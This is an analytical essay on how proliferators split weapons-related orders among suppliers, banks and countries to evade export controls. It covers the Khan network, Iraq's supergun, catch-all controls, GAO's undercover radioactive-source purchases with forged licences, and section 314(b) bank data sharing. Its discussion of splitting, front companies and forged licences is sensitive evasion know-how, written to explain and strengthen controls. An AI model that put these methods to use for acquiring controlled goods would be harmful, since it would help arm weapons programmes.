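The company's statements about the parts' intended use were not entirely consistent. The Washington Times (2004) reported that, according to the parent company, the buyer had never identified the use. But a representative quoted in Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* said, "We were told that it was for the oil and gas industry." He added that he could not tell what a part was for by looking at it. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, also reported that the company had set up the factory specifically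 to make these components. That would have been a good reason to ask the customer more questions, although the company would also have had a commercial incentive to avoid asking them.

No licensing officer examined the order. The police found that Malaysia's atomic energy law did not cover such components, and the metal that SCOPE used was not a controlled item. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. SCOPE's parent company said it had no duty to report the exports to the government beyond routine customs procedures.

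SCOPE sent four consignments of metal parts between December 2002 and August 2003, and every document the police found gave Dubai as the destination. A Malaysian customs officer who opened a box would have had to recognise the parts, doubt the paperwork and find a law under which to stop the shipment.

After the seizure, the police showed photographs of the parts to specialists from Malaysia's nuclear regulator and nuclear research institute, who found it difficult to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The regulator wrote that they could "easily be fitted into many industrial or home components", and that nobody could determine their use without seeing a large part of the assembly. If so, better training alone would not have enabled customs officers to identify the parts.

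The police findings warrant caution. The prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, though he had no management role, and the government had an interest in showing that nobody in Malaysia could have known. The police also argued that SCOPE's parts could not make a complete centrifuge, but this would have been true of any workshop in the network. But Albright and Hinderstein, who were not part of the Malaysian government, also thought the owners seemed unaware of what the network was doing, and added that many suppliers had little reason to check the cover stories they heard.

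### From Dubai to the BBC China

The network's workshops sent parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates, documents that state who will use the goods. Members of the network then repackaged the parts and sent them to Libya. Dubai's free trade zone had few meaningful controls, and some items passed through it more than once. Officials in the country of manufacture saw an export to Dubai, while officials in Dubai saw cargo in transit. A false certificate would have misled them even if the whole plant had travelled in one shipment, but splitting made the certificate more believable, because a box of metal rings is much easier to pass off as oil equipment than an enrichment plant is.

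On 4 October 2003 a German-owned ship, the BBC China, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy on its way from Dubai to Libya. According to one account in *AQ Khan Redux*, a 2023 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, US and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. The officials removed five, which held thousands of parts from SCOPE. Western intelligence agencies had informants inside the network and knew where the goods were going, so the officials did not have to work out what the parts were for.

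The agencies missed centrifuge parts from Turkey that were also on the ship and later reached Libya. Libya reported the delivery to the IAEA and US intelligence in March 2004, after giving up its weapons programme. Tahir told the Malaysian police that he had also sent electrical equipment from Turkey to Libya two weeks after the seizure, and that nobody had stopped it. If Tahir was telling the truth, the agencies knew a good deal about the Malaysian factory but did not know the full order it was helping to fill.

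### Iraq's purchases before 1991

Iraq had also divided its centrifuge order, giving drawings of single components to four European firms. Besides splitting the order, it secretly bought half of H&H Metalform, a German machine maker with seven employees, in 1987, and acquired Matrix Churchill, a leading British toolmaker, through a chain of companies. Export controls rely partly on sellers to question their customers, and a seller secretly owned by its customer is unlikely to do so. According to exportcontrols.info, a website about illicit nuclear trade, such arrangements are very hard to detect without inside knowledge. German prosecutors discovered Iraq's stake in H&H by accident in the early 1990s.

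Iraq also benefited from differences between national laws. A French dealer who offered it a special steel for centrifuges had trouble getting an export licence, so he introduced the Iraqis to a middleman, who bought the steel from an Austrian firm. The sale needed no licence because of loopholes in Austrian law, and prosecutors brought no case against either the firm or the middleman. British officials had feared in 1978 that effective controls in one country would similarly lead buyers of inverters to go to another.

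When Iraq tried to buy something closer to a complete plant, its suppliers understood much more. In 1987 it asked two German companies for a metal foundry under a civilian cover story. Khidir Hamza, who led the Iraqi delegation, later told Albright that the companies' representatives openly said they knew the equipment was not for peaceful purposes, and that they even helped the Iraqis look for cover stories. Iraq eventually declined the offer. If his account is accurate, sellers who see the whole purchase may recognise its purpose and still be willing to sell.

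### The supergun

The clearest example of licensing officials receiving related orders separately is Iraq's attempt in the late 1980s to build an enormous long-range gun designed by the engineer Gerald Bull. Iraq ordered sections of the barrel from British firms as steel tubes.

The manufacturers asked the government about these orders. In June 1988 Walter Somers, an engineering firm in the English Midlands, asked the Department of Trade and Industry whether it needed a licence to send metal tubes to Bull's company in Belgium. In July Sheffield Forgemasters asked about tubes for a petrochemical process in Iraq. Two years later the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told Parliament that the department had decided the goods did not need licences (Hansard, 1990). Firms could freely export material for petrochemical works, and the Iraqi orders carried the number of a genuine petrochemical project.

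Walter Somers also told the department that somebody had approached the company about aiming equipment. Officials replied that they would refuse a licence for this, but did nothing more "in the absence of a connection between this and any other orders", according to a written answer in Hansard (1990). Steel tubes could be pipes, but the enquiry about aiming equipment suggested a weapon. The department also had descriptions and drawings from both firms, but it never received a specification for the whole gun.

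The Ministry of Defence, which had the people best able to recognise a gun, saw even less of the order because it had dealt with only one of the two suppliers. According to another answer in Hansard (1990), it had records of two telephone conversations in 1988 between Walter Somers and one of its metals experts, but it had not communicated with Sheffield Forgemasters about the tubes before the seizure. The prime minister later confirmed that both departments had been involved in the Walter Somers case (John Major Archive, *PMQT Written Answers*, 1990).

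Splitting may not be the main explanation, though. Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative MP, said he had approached two departments and probably a third agency on Walter Somers's behalf more than two years before the statement to Parliament. He said he had offered to have the firm withdraw from the contract, or fulfil it so that officials could trace the goods. The Herald reported that an official inquiry into British exports to Iraq later heard about a confidential briefing that appeared to support him. If Miller's warning was as clear as he said, the government's main failure was not acting on it.

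Customs officers detained the last eight tubes at Teesport on 10 April 1990. Opposition MPs said that 44 others had already reached Iraq. Ridley did not confirm the number, but he said that Iraq could not build a complete, full-sized gun from the parts Britain had supplied.

### Separating splitting from other problems

These buyers used several methods at once, so a failure to stop them may not have been due to splitting. Splitting was probably the cause if an official who could see all the parts together would have stopped the sale.

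| What helped the buyer | Example | Would seeing all the parts have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Each workshop made some of a centrifuge's 100 or so components | Yes, if the official could recognise the machine and had the power to act |
| False end-user statements | Certificates concealed that parts were going to Libya | Partly, because a full set of parts would contradict an innocent explanation |
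| Front companies | Pakistan bought through companies in Japan and Singapore | Only if the official knew that they were buying for the same customer |
| Weak laws | Malaysia did not control SCOPE's components | No, because officials had no rule to apply |
| Officials who chose not to act | Governments put relations with Pakistan first | No, because they already had evidence |

Front companies make splitting more effective because they hide that separate orders come from the same buyer. An official can look up two parts ordered in Pakistan's own name under one buyer, but if Pakistan orders them through two companies, the official first has to discover how the companies are connected.

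The officials in the last row held back for both intelligence and diplomatic reasons. According to Laufer, US intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan because they wanted to keep watching him. Watching a network can reveal more of its members, but it also lets the network keep trading. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States reduced its pressure on Pakistan over the nuclear programme because it wanted the country's help. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reports that an official at the US arms control agency later said the State Department may have influenced a nuclear smuggling trial for fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan.

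### How investigators discovered the programmes

Licence review exposed none of these programmes.

| Programme | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Pakistan's centrifuge plant | British customs noticed a pattern of purchases in 1978, three years after the buying began |
| Iraq's supergun | The government received intelligence about the project shortly before the 1990 seizure |
| Iraq's centrifuge purchases | International inspectors investigated after the 1991 Gulf War |
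| Libya's centrifuge order | Intelligence agencies penetrated Khan's network, and Libya then disclosed its programme |

Intelligence agencies also made mistakes. Until 1978 US analysts expected Pakistan to make a bomb from plutonium, which comes from used reactor fuel and does not require enrichment, so they had little reason to watch for purchases of inverters. In 1974 they judged it "highly unlikely" that a country could build a secret centrifuge plant without their noticing some sign of it. In their later assessment, they did not discuss whether a country might buy such a plant as dual-use parts.

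Investigators learned most once they could examine the programmes from the buyer's side, where the parts and payment records were together. They gained this access only because the buyer had lost a war or decided to cooperate. Iraq had to explain its purchases after its defeat, and inspectors checked its answers against suppliers' records and intelligence. In Libya, which cooperated, inspectors examined payment and shipping documents and interviewed scientists and members of the network. For the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), they also compared centrifuge drawings and inventoried the equipment Libya had handed over.

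The table may make licence review look less effective than it was. A refusal that ends a weapons programme early is unlikely to become a famous case, and outsiders may never learn what the buyer was planning. Licence checks also caused some of the delays that gave intelligence agencies more time. But when investigators have been able to reconstruct a large programme, they have usually found that many of its parts passed a licence check or never went through one.

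### Did the controls fail?

Albright and Hinderstein think the system of nuclear controls performed very poorly in the Khan case. The network traded for more than two decades, and they estimate that Libya could have assembled its plant within another four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. Their research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, has questioned whether the informal arrangements among supplier countries are worth saving.

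Richard Williamson, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, took a more favourable view in a secret report of August 1981. Since November 1978, the United States had sent about 300 diplomatic messages asking other governments to block sales to Pakistan. Williamson judged the effort "relatively successful", especially against enrichment. It had stopped Switzerland from supplying centrifuge rotors, for example, and had halted French deliveries of another component after the first 1,000.

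Williamson was assessing a policy that his own agency helped to run. The successes also depended on daily contact between intelligence agencies and the officials who drafted the messages, so they are better evidence for blocking a known buyer's purchases than for relying on a published list. The Carter administration recognised that export controls could not disrupt Pakistan's purchases enough, and it also tried diplomatic pressure and offers of aid.

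The controls probably made the parts more expensive. Khan said the companies that bought equipment for Pakistan charged commissions of 15–25%. Libya reportedly paid the network more than $100 million. According to RUSI, some of the goods Khan sold were so poorly made that he had to send replacements. Months spent waiting for a replacement may matter more than a 25% commission, which is unlikely to deter a government that badly wants a nuclear weapon.

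Libya's biggest difficulty was that it never received any rotating parts for the 10,000 machines it had ordered, so it could not complete any of them. The South African company had tried to make rotors and failed. According to Dawn's summary of an Institute for Science and International Security report, the network seemed to have trouble finding any workshop to make the most sensitive parts. Export controls may have helped by making it riskier for the most capable firms to take part. But the parts were also very hard to make, and nobody can say how much each obstacle contributed.

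Researchers also disagree about how much the network could have achieved with the parts it delivered. RUSI notes that some accounts blame Libya's slow progress on a lack of expertise and state capacity, and that much of its equipment barely left the packing crates. Other researchers doubt that a determined country needs a supplier like Khan. Iran and North Korea did much of their own buying abroad, and both later built working centrifuge plants.

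A delay is useful only if somebody uses it. Britain and the United States knew about Pakistan's centrifuge plant by 1978, but other interests limited what they were willing to do, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Libya still lacked the rotating parts for its centrifuges when the ship BBC China stopped at Taranto.

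## Controlling harmless-looking goods by their end use

A catch-all control requires a licence for goods that are not on any control list if the exporter knows, or is told by the government, that they are for a weapon. Malaysia had no such control, so its officials had no rule they could use to stop the centrifuge parts made there for Libya.

An end-use control works well against functional splitting because the parts of a machine may have nothing in common except their purpose. If a pump and a motor are both for the same enrichment plant, each needs a licence for that reason alone. An official does not have to see the rest of the order or recognise the machine.

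A buyer who splits an order among many firms gives more people a chance to discover what it is for. Suppose each seller independently has a 2% chance of finding out. With four sellers, the chance that at least one finds out is about 8%. With 100 sellers, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The real figure could be much lower, because sellers who hear the same convincing cover story tend to be fooled together. A seller who finds out may stop only one part of the order unless they tell the authorities.

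### How catch-all controls spread

The United States has had a catch-all control for nuclear uses since the early 1980s, according to *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department official. In December 1990 the government launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which added similar controls for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Nilsson says this came after US officials discovered that Iraq was using low-level dual-use goods to make weapons. That explanation fits the dates better than the one in *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* (Aoi, 2016), which presents the initiative as a response to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which happened a year later.

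The initiative also made it safer to shorten the control lists as the Cold War ended. The United States processed 175,000 individual export licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. With a catch-all control, the government could stop reviewing most of these exports and still intervene in the few that worried it.

Germany tightened its law in the same period and added a catch-all control, after the public learned that German firms had helped Libya and Iraq with weapons programmes. But the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) noted that the United States was still the only country with formal export controls on dual-use goods for nuclear weapons. A buyer turned away by an American firm could therefore try suppliers in almost any other country.

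The European Union and Australia soon followed with catch-all controls in 1995, and Japan did the same in 1996. Argentina's controls date from 1997 and Russia's from 1999, according to the Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology* (2001). By then, all but a few members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on missile exports, had catch-all controls. European governments had an extra reason to agree on common rules because goods would soon move freely between their countries, and a buyer could then have exported them from whichever country had the weakest controls. In 2000 the EU extended its catch-all control to some military uses.

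In April 2004, less than seven months after the seizure of Libya's centrifuge parts, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It calls for "appropriate" controls, which leaves states much freedom, so it did not create a worldwide catch-all control. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010.

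### What a US exporter has to do

A US exporter first checks whether a product is on the control list. It usually isn't; Nilsson said that more than 95% of US exports were unlisted. The exporter then has to consider two possible triggers for a licence.

One trigger for these controls is the exporter's knowledge. Under the nuclear rule in *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations, exporters need a licence if they "know" that an item will be used "directly or indirectly" in certain nuclear activities, though the rule exempts some destinations. The word "indirectly" matters for split orders because it means the rule can cover a machine tool that will make parts for a weapons plant, as well as the parts themselves.

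The other trigger is a notice from the government telling an exporter that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that a weapons programme will get the goods. This applies even if the exporter knows nothing about the buyer's plans. When the controls began, exporters complained that they did not know which buyers and uses worried officials, so the government began to answer their questions by letter and to publish the names of some buyers.

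US export rules define knowledge broadly to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning the facts. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, this standard has been in the rules since 1996. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a test based on what a "reasonable person" would know, but it was still quoting the old definition in 2025.

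Exporters also have to look for warning signs, which US officials call red flags. Nilsson's example is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. In real cases, the signs have included a delivery address that belonged to a grocery store and a buyer with no credit history or internet presence. None of these proves that the buyer is lying, since a legitimate new company may also have no credit history. But a seller who ships without getting a good explanation may later have to persuade officials that they didn't ignore obvious signs.

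If the exporter applies for a licence, the Commerce Department consults other departments, most often Defense, Energy and State. They consider whether the product suits its stated use, how much it could contribute to a weapon, and how likely the buyer is to pass it on. They also look at both companies' licensing history and the importing country's record on weapons. Intelligence agencies often take part. The exporter usually knows far more about the product than the government, but the government may know more about the buyer. A licence application combines their information.

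### What "aware" means in European law

Article 4 of the European Union's 2021 regulation has three triggers, and their wording differs in ways that matter.

| What the exporter has | What it must concern | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A notice from the national authority | Goods that "are or may be intended" for a prohibited use | The exporter needs a licence |
| Awareness | Goods that "are intended" for such a use | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
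| Grounds for suspicion, if national law includes this trigger | Goods that "are or may be intended" for such a use | National law can require a licence |

Article 4 covers goods for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles that can carry them, or for military uses in a country under an arms embargo. It also covers parts for illegally exported military equipment. It applies even if the buyer intends only some of the goods for such a use.

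The regulation does not define "aware". On a plain reading, an exporter who thinks a weapons use is merely possible is not aware of one, because the goods must be intended for that use. Article 4 has no equivalent of the American language about high probability or avoiding the facts. The next article, on unlisted surveillance technology, refers to an exporter who is aware "according to its due diligence findings", which implies that the exporter has looked into the matter. Article 4 lacks those words, although the regulation's introduction says exporters should screen their transactions for risks.

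A US exporter who knows that goods will be used for weapons needs a licence, whereas a European exporter has to notify the authority, which decides whether a licence is needed. Britain has kept the European approach since leaving the EU, and under its version of *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), the exporter notifies a minister. But the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that British law also covers people who only suspect that goods may be for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

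Sweden is stricter than the EU minimum. According to the Government of Sweden's *Strategisk exportkontroll 2025*, companies must notify the authority if they ought to be aware of a prohibited use or have reason to suspect one. Failing to do so is a crime.

### One order, with and without information

Norvik, an invented firm, makes ordinary air compressors for garages and factories, which are not on any control list. A trading company called Delta orders six for a bottling plant in a country that is not under an arms embargo.

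In the first version, Norvik looks Delta up and finds a real bottling plant at the delivery address. Delta asks for spare parts and an installation visit, as most customers do. Norvik has no reason to suspect anything and has heard nothing from the government, so it ships the compressors without a licence. If Delta has lied, the control has failed, but Norvik has done nothing wrong.

In the second version, the compressors and the price are the same, but a Norvik engineer notices that the delivery address belongs to an institute that develops nuclear missiles. Delta refuses an installation visit and will not say why. Norvik's obligations now depend on where it is and what else it learns.

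| What Norvik knows | United States | EU country without the suspicion trigger | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Ship | Ship | Ship |
| The institute's address and Delta's refusal | Apply for a licence or turn down the order | Probably no duty | Notify the authority |
| Delta admits that the compressors are for missiles | Apply for a licence or turn down the order | Notify the authority | Notify the authority |
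| The government has told Norvik that it needs a licence | Apply for a licence or turn down the order | Apply for a licence or turn down the order | Apply for a licence or turn down the order |

An application would not necessarily be refused. The institute might share an industrial estate with a genuine bottling plant, and an official could check this with the embassy. The official might also know that the institute had recently bought other equipment that works with compressors, a fact Norvik could not have learned from its own order.

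### How often governments use these controls

Governments publish little about catch-all licences. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) values individual licences for "other/non-listed items" at €3.2 billion in 2024, or 9% of the value of all individual licences. That category seems broader than catch-all licences, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit. EU countries refused 487 applications for dual-use exports of all kinds that year, about one for every 38 individual licences they granted.

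Baker McKenzie's *Sweden*, a law firm's summary of official statistics, reports that exporters in Sweden made ten applications under the catch-all provision in one year and the authority denied one. If other countries of Sweden's size have similar numbers, very few exporters apply for a catch-all licence.

The British government refused 600 standard individual export licences in 2024, compared with an average of 304 a year from 2008 to 2023, according to the law firm Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025). Most of the refusals were for exports to China, and Cooley links them particularly to new controls on military end uses. Officials still granted 95% of the licences they decided on.

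The number of refusals is a poor measure of how many exports the controls stop, because exporters seldom apply when they expect a refusal. Until March 2000, the US government's policy was to deny licences for unlisted goods to certain Indian and Pakistani organisations. It then switched to presuming approval. Applications for missile-related licences rose from 469 in fiscal year 1999 to 942 in 2000, which the Commerce Department attributed partly to the new policy. About a third of the 942 were for unlisted goods, so those goods could account for at most two-thirds of the increase. Still, some exporters had apparently been giving up sales without applying, so those sales were never counted as refusals.

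None of these figures shows how many shipments reached a weapons programme because the seller suspected nothing. They also leave out buyers who went elsewhere after a seller asked an awkward question.

### Proving what an exporter knew

In 2001 the Commerce Department admitted that cases under the "knowing" standard were difficult to detect, investigate and prosecute. Prosecutors can infer little about an exporter's state of mind from ordinary goods, so they need other evidence.

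Muhammed Ismail and his sons Kamran and Imran Khan bought goods in the United States for Pakistani nuclear, space and laser organisations in 2012 and 2013. *Case Study* (Leahy and Stricker, 2018) describes four of the purchases. One was a spectrometer on the US control list. The others, including plastic film and radio components, were not listed but needed a licence because of who would receive them. The family's e-mails showed that they knew the law and the real customers, and wanted to avoid detection. All three men pleaded guilty.

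The companies that sold them the goods knew less, because the family claimed that everything would stay in the United States. But the manufacturer of the radio components had recently received several inquiries for the same part in the same quantity. It wrote to Imran Khan, "I have reason to believe that these parts might be ultimately exported". He assured the company that they would not be, and it shipped them with a warning about export law. Another supplier had already refused a request from his father.

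Leahy and Stricker think the sellers' checks were very poor, because a quick internet search would have shown that one delivery address was a grocery store. They also say that a company cannot make the buyer solely responsible for obeying the law. The manufacturer noticed the most important clue, a pattern across several inquiries, but accepted the word of the person it suspected.

A buyer's assurances also failed to protect Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software and equipment. In July 2025 it pleaded guilty to export violations and agreed to a $140 million settlement with the US government. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, explains that the company kept doing business with a Chinese military university after the government put the university on a published list of restricted buyers. The orders came from an organisation with another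 name. The licence requirement came from the list, so this was not a pure catch-all case, but Cadence's civil liability depended on whether it had reason to know that the two buyers were the same.

Employees in different parts of Cadence each had some of the evidence. Sales staff had written to the buyer at university e-mail addresses, technicians had installed equipment on university premises, and finance staff could find no credit history for the buyer. The government did not allege that Cadence's only export control officer knew any of this. Under US law, however, a court may combine what different employees know and attribute the total to the company, though it cannot establish intent this way. This is similar to how aggregation rules combine split transactions.

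Carlson, who advises companies on export controls, sees the case as part of a shift towards penalising exporters for what they had reason to know. In 2024 the government also fined a Pennsylvania company $5.8 million for sending low-level items to buyers connected with Chinese military programmes. These settlements suggest that the broad definition of knowledge has made enforcement easier than it looked in 2001, at least when there are e-mails and customer records to use as evidence.

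### Goods that end up in Russia

Since 2022 the EU has banned exports to Russia of all listed dual-use goods, with limited exceptions, and of many related goods that could help Russia's military or industry. Because these bans are based on destination, an exporter no longer has to work out what a Russian customer will do with the goods.

The ban also covers indirect sales, so exporters still need to judge whether a customer in another country will send the goods on to Russia. In September 2024 the Commission published guidance from the G7 countries on how to recognise such resales. Western governments have also agreed on a Common High Priority List of items critical to Russian weapons, which Britain pointed out to exporters in 2025, according to Strong & Herd's *2025 Export Control Highlights*. The list identifies goods by the customs codes that exporters and customs officers already use.

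In effect, governments have partly returned to lists. Under a catch-all control, every exporter has to be alert to every sale, while the priority list identifies which ordinary-looking goods deserve extra questions. The Commission says the EU has used battlefield information to expand its restrictions. This helps with functional splitting because a finished weapon shows which parts belong together, but governments get the information only after the buyer has obtained at least some of the parts.

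### Objections and replies

Exporters have long complained that the rules are vague. Export Law Blog pointed out that the US definition of knowledge does not specify when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. The Cadence settlement gives a partial answer, but exporters want a clear one before they ship. Governments can make the rules clearer by publishing the names of buyers they are worried about. This works well until a buyer starts using another name, after which sellers have to interpret clues again.

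End-use rules may have to be somewhat vague. An exporter can look up whether a product meets a technical specification, but no specification can cover everything that might make a bottling plant's order look suspicious. If the government published a complete list of warning signs, dishonest buyers could learn to avoid them.

Small firms bear much of the burden. Few will ever need a catch-all licence, but they all have to watch for the rare customer who is lying. Nilsson acknowledged that the controls had sometimes been a burden on both industry and government. The EU regulation allows for differences in size, so a company with ten employees does not need the same compliance programme as a multinational. This makes compliance more affordable for small firms but may also make them easier to deceive.

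The National Academies panel worried that broad controls would also be less effective, because officials who review too many exports pay less attention to each one. It recommended concentrating on a limited set of goods and specific countries. Catch-all controls avoid part of this problem because they produce few applications. But they shift the screening to exporters, who may also have trouble staying alert if they go years without seeing a genuine case.

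Critics can also point out that a government notice is only as reliable as the intelligence behind it. In 1991 the panel noted that governments kept secret which missile programmes worried them, which made it hard for companies to cooperate. The main reply is that a licensing officer can do little with intelligence without a legal power to act on it.

The controls also vary by country. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) shows that 16 of the 27 EU countries have adopted the suspicion trigger, though Belgium has done so only in part. The other 11 include Germany, France and the Netherlands. A seller in Austria with grounds to suspect a customer therefore needs a licence, while one in Germany may have no duty until suspicion becomes awareness or the authorities intervene. Authorities in all 27 countries can still require a licence by notifying the exporter, and they generally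 have to tell one another when they do. But they must first know about the order, and a German seller who only suspects a customer does not have to tell them.

A rule based on knowledge can reward a seller for not asking questions. If Norvik never asks about the delivery address, it may never learn anything that would oblige it to act. To address this, the American definition treats deliberate avoidance as evidence of knowledge, and the Swedish rule includes what a company ought to have known. Neither does much about a seller who has seen no warning signs and simply isn't curious. A general duty to investigate every customer would cover such sellers, but it would also subject thousands of honest sales to the kind of scrutiny that a catch-all control is supposed to reserve for suspicious ones.

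## When no single checker sees all the parts

An end-use control depends on what the seller knows, and a seller who handles only one part of an order may see nothing unusual. Splitting goods or payments among several sellers or banks can hide their total in the same way. If Ana deposits $4,000 in cash at each of three banks on one day, no bank has to count her deposits at the others, so her $12,000 goes unreported even though every bank followed the rule. More generally, if each of *m* sellers or banks allows a customer up to *T*, one customer can reach *m* × *T*.

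To stop people from splitting transactions among several banks or sellers, someone has to combine the records. Banks or sellers can ask one another about a suspicious customer, and governments can tell one another which buyers they have refused. A shared system can record every sale as it happens and block a buyer who exceeds the limit. Requiring approval for every purchase is the most intrusive option for honest buyers.

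### Undercover purchases of radioactive material

Hospitals, oil companies and food producers use small sealed sources of radioactive material. In the United States, their owners need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over its role. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts quantities of each material into categories by danger. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that could permanently injure somebody, category 2 at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times. Two large category 3 sources can therefore add up to a category 2 quantity.

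For *Nuclear Security* (2016), GAO tested whether a buyer could take advantage of this. Investigators set up three fictitious companies, rented empty premises for each and applied for licences to own a source just below category 2. They deliberately did nothing to make the premises look like a business. Officials visited all three and refused two of the applications. At the third, the official accepted the company's assurances and handed over a licence at the end of the visit.

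One seller saw the licence and signed a commitment to supply a source. The investigators then altered the licence and obtained a commitment from another seller. Together, the two sources would have made a category 2 quantity, for which the company should have faced stricter security checks. Neither seller had to contact the regulator, and neither could see the other's sale.

GAO had done something similar in 2007, when two suppliers' commitments added up to category 3. In 2022 it went further and paid for the goods, using shell companies and forged licences to buy category 3 quantities from two sellers (*Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, 2022). GAO refused the deliveries, so the material went back. According to the NRC, a third order failed because somebody recognised the licence as a fake.

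These tests prove that such purchases were possible, but they were too few to estimate how often a buyer would succeed. They also combined splitting with forgery, so a seller who had checked the altered licence with the regulator could have discovered the fraud without knowing about the other purchase.

Companies that make synthetic DNA also screen orders separately. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made public in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped orders that screening was meant to catch. That April, the White House had issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it.

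### How the nuclear regulator responded

Sellers of category 1 and 2 material must confirm a buyer's licence with the regulator, either directly or through an online system. The system compares the amount the licence allows with the buyer's holdings in a national database. If the buyer is already over the limit, the seller gets an error message and has to contact the regulator.

The NRC could extend licence checks to category 3, track category 3 sources in the database, or both. Checking licences would stop most forgeries, but it would not provide a running total. Suppose a company has a genuine licence for eight units of some material and orders eight from each of two sellers. Each seller checks the licence and learns that the company may own eight units. The regulator would need a record of the first sale to stop the second.

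The NRC has considered both measures for years. In 2009 its staff recommended tracking category 3 sources, partly because buyers could accumulate enough of them to reach category 2 quantities, but the commissioners split two to two. In 2017 the staff advised against both tracking and compulsory licence checks. The agency decided in favour of licence checks in December 2021, and its staff drafted a rule a year later. The rule would have required category 3 sellers to confirm each licence online or with the authority that issued it (NRC, 2024).

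In March 2024 the commissioners tied two to two again, so the NRC never formally proposed the rule. Since 2012, GAO had made 18 recommendations to the NRC on reducing the risk of a dirty bomb, which uses conventional explosives to scatter radioactive material. Later in 2024, GAO reported that the NRC had not carried out 11 of them. As of March 2026, the NRC had taken no further action on category 3 licence checks.

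The NRC has made some smaller changes. According to GAO, guidance from 2019 requires officials to visit every unknown applicant in person, which should make it harder for a fictitious company to get a genuine licence. The NRC also plans to test QR codes and other features that would make licences harder to forge, and expects to finish in early 2027. Sellers still could not use these features to find out what a buyer had already bought elsewhere.

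GAO and the NRC disagree about how much harm a category 3 source could do. GAO says a dirty bomb containing one could cause billions of dollars in social and economic costs. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it judges the risk of such bombs mainly by prompt deaths and direct health effects from radiation, and that its rules keep materials of every category secure. This is a reasonable argument for lighter rules on a single category 3 source, but a weaker answer to GAO's tests, because a buyer may be able to combine category 3 sources into a category 2 quantity, which the NRC considers significant.

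The NRC now wants to relax some rules for the higher categories too. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (NRC, April 2026) proposes that owners of category 2 material no longer have to verify every week that it is still there. The agency argues that people use many of these sources daily and would soon notice a loss.

### Banks that compare notes

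US banks can ask one another about customers under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law that Congress passed in 2001. Sharing is voluntary. Institutions that register may exchange information to identify suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and the law protects them from liability for doing so.

In June 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced guidance clarifying that the programme also covers suspected fraud. Under the guidance, banks can share information such as security camera footage, IP addresses and accounts with similar identifying details. A bank may warn another about a person even if it has no reason to think that person is a customer there, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*. But banks may not share suspicious activity reports or reveal that one exists, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).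 If Ana's first bank finds her deposit odd, it can describe the deposit to the other two banks and ask what they have seen, but it can't tell them whether it has reported her.

Banks are making more use of the programme. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) counted about 26,400 suspicious activity reports that mentioned it. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counted more than 65,480, although the number of registered institutions had fallen from 7,790 to about 7,200. These were still only about 1.4% of the 4.8 million reports filed that year. Banks may also have shared information that led to no report, for example because it cleared a customer.

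Legal doubts may discourage some banks from sharing fraud data. Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator, told American Banker that the law's protection covers money laundering rather than fraud, and that no court has tested FinCEN's broader reading. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* adds that a later administration could rewrite the guidance.

A more basic limitation is that somebody has to become suspicious first. A single $4,000 deposit would not prompt most banks to contact their competitors. Section 314(a) gives law enforcement agencies a related power to ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they have accounts or transactions for a named suspect. In fiscal year 2025 the agencies asked about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. The average of more than nine per subject suggests that the records of one person's dealings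 are often scattered. But the agencies must already have credible evidence against the person, so these requests are better for tracing a suspect's money than for discovering an unknown splitter.

### Sharing refusals

Export officials have a narrower arrangement. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's weapons programme, the Nuclear Suppliers Group added controls on dual-use goods and agreed to share licence refusals. When a member refuses a licence for goods on the dual-use list, it notifies the others, who should consult it before approving an essentially identical export. Each country still makes its own final decision. The European Union's 2021 export regulation has a similar rule for member countries, and an authority that approves the export after consulting must explain why.

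Sharing refusals makes it harder for a buyer to take a blocked order to another country, as British officials had feared Pakistan would do. It takes fairly little work, since countries refuse far fewer licences than they grant. It also doesn't affect most honest buyers, because their names never enter the system.

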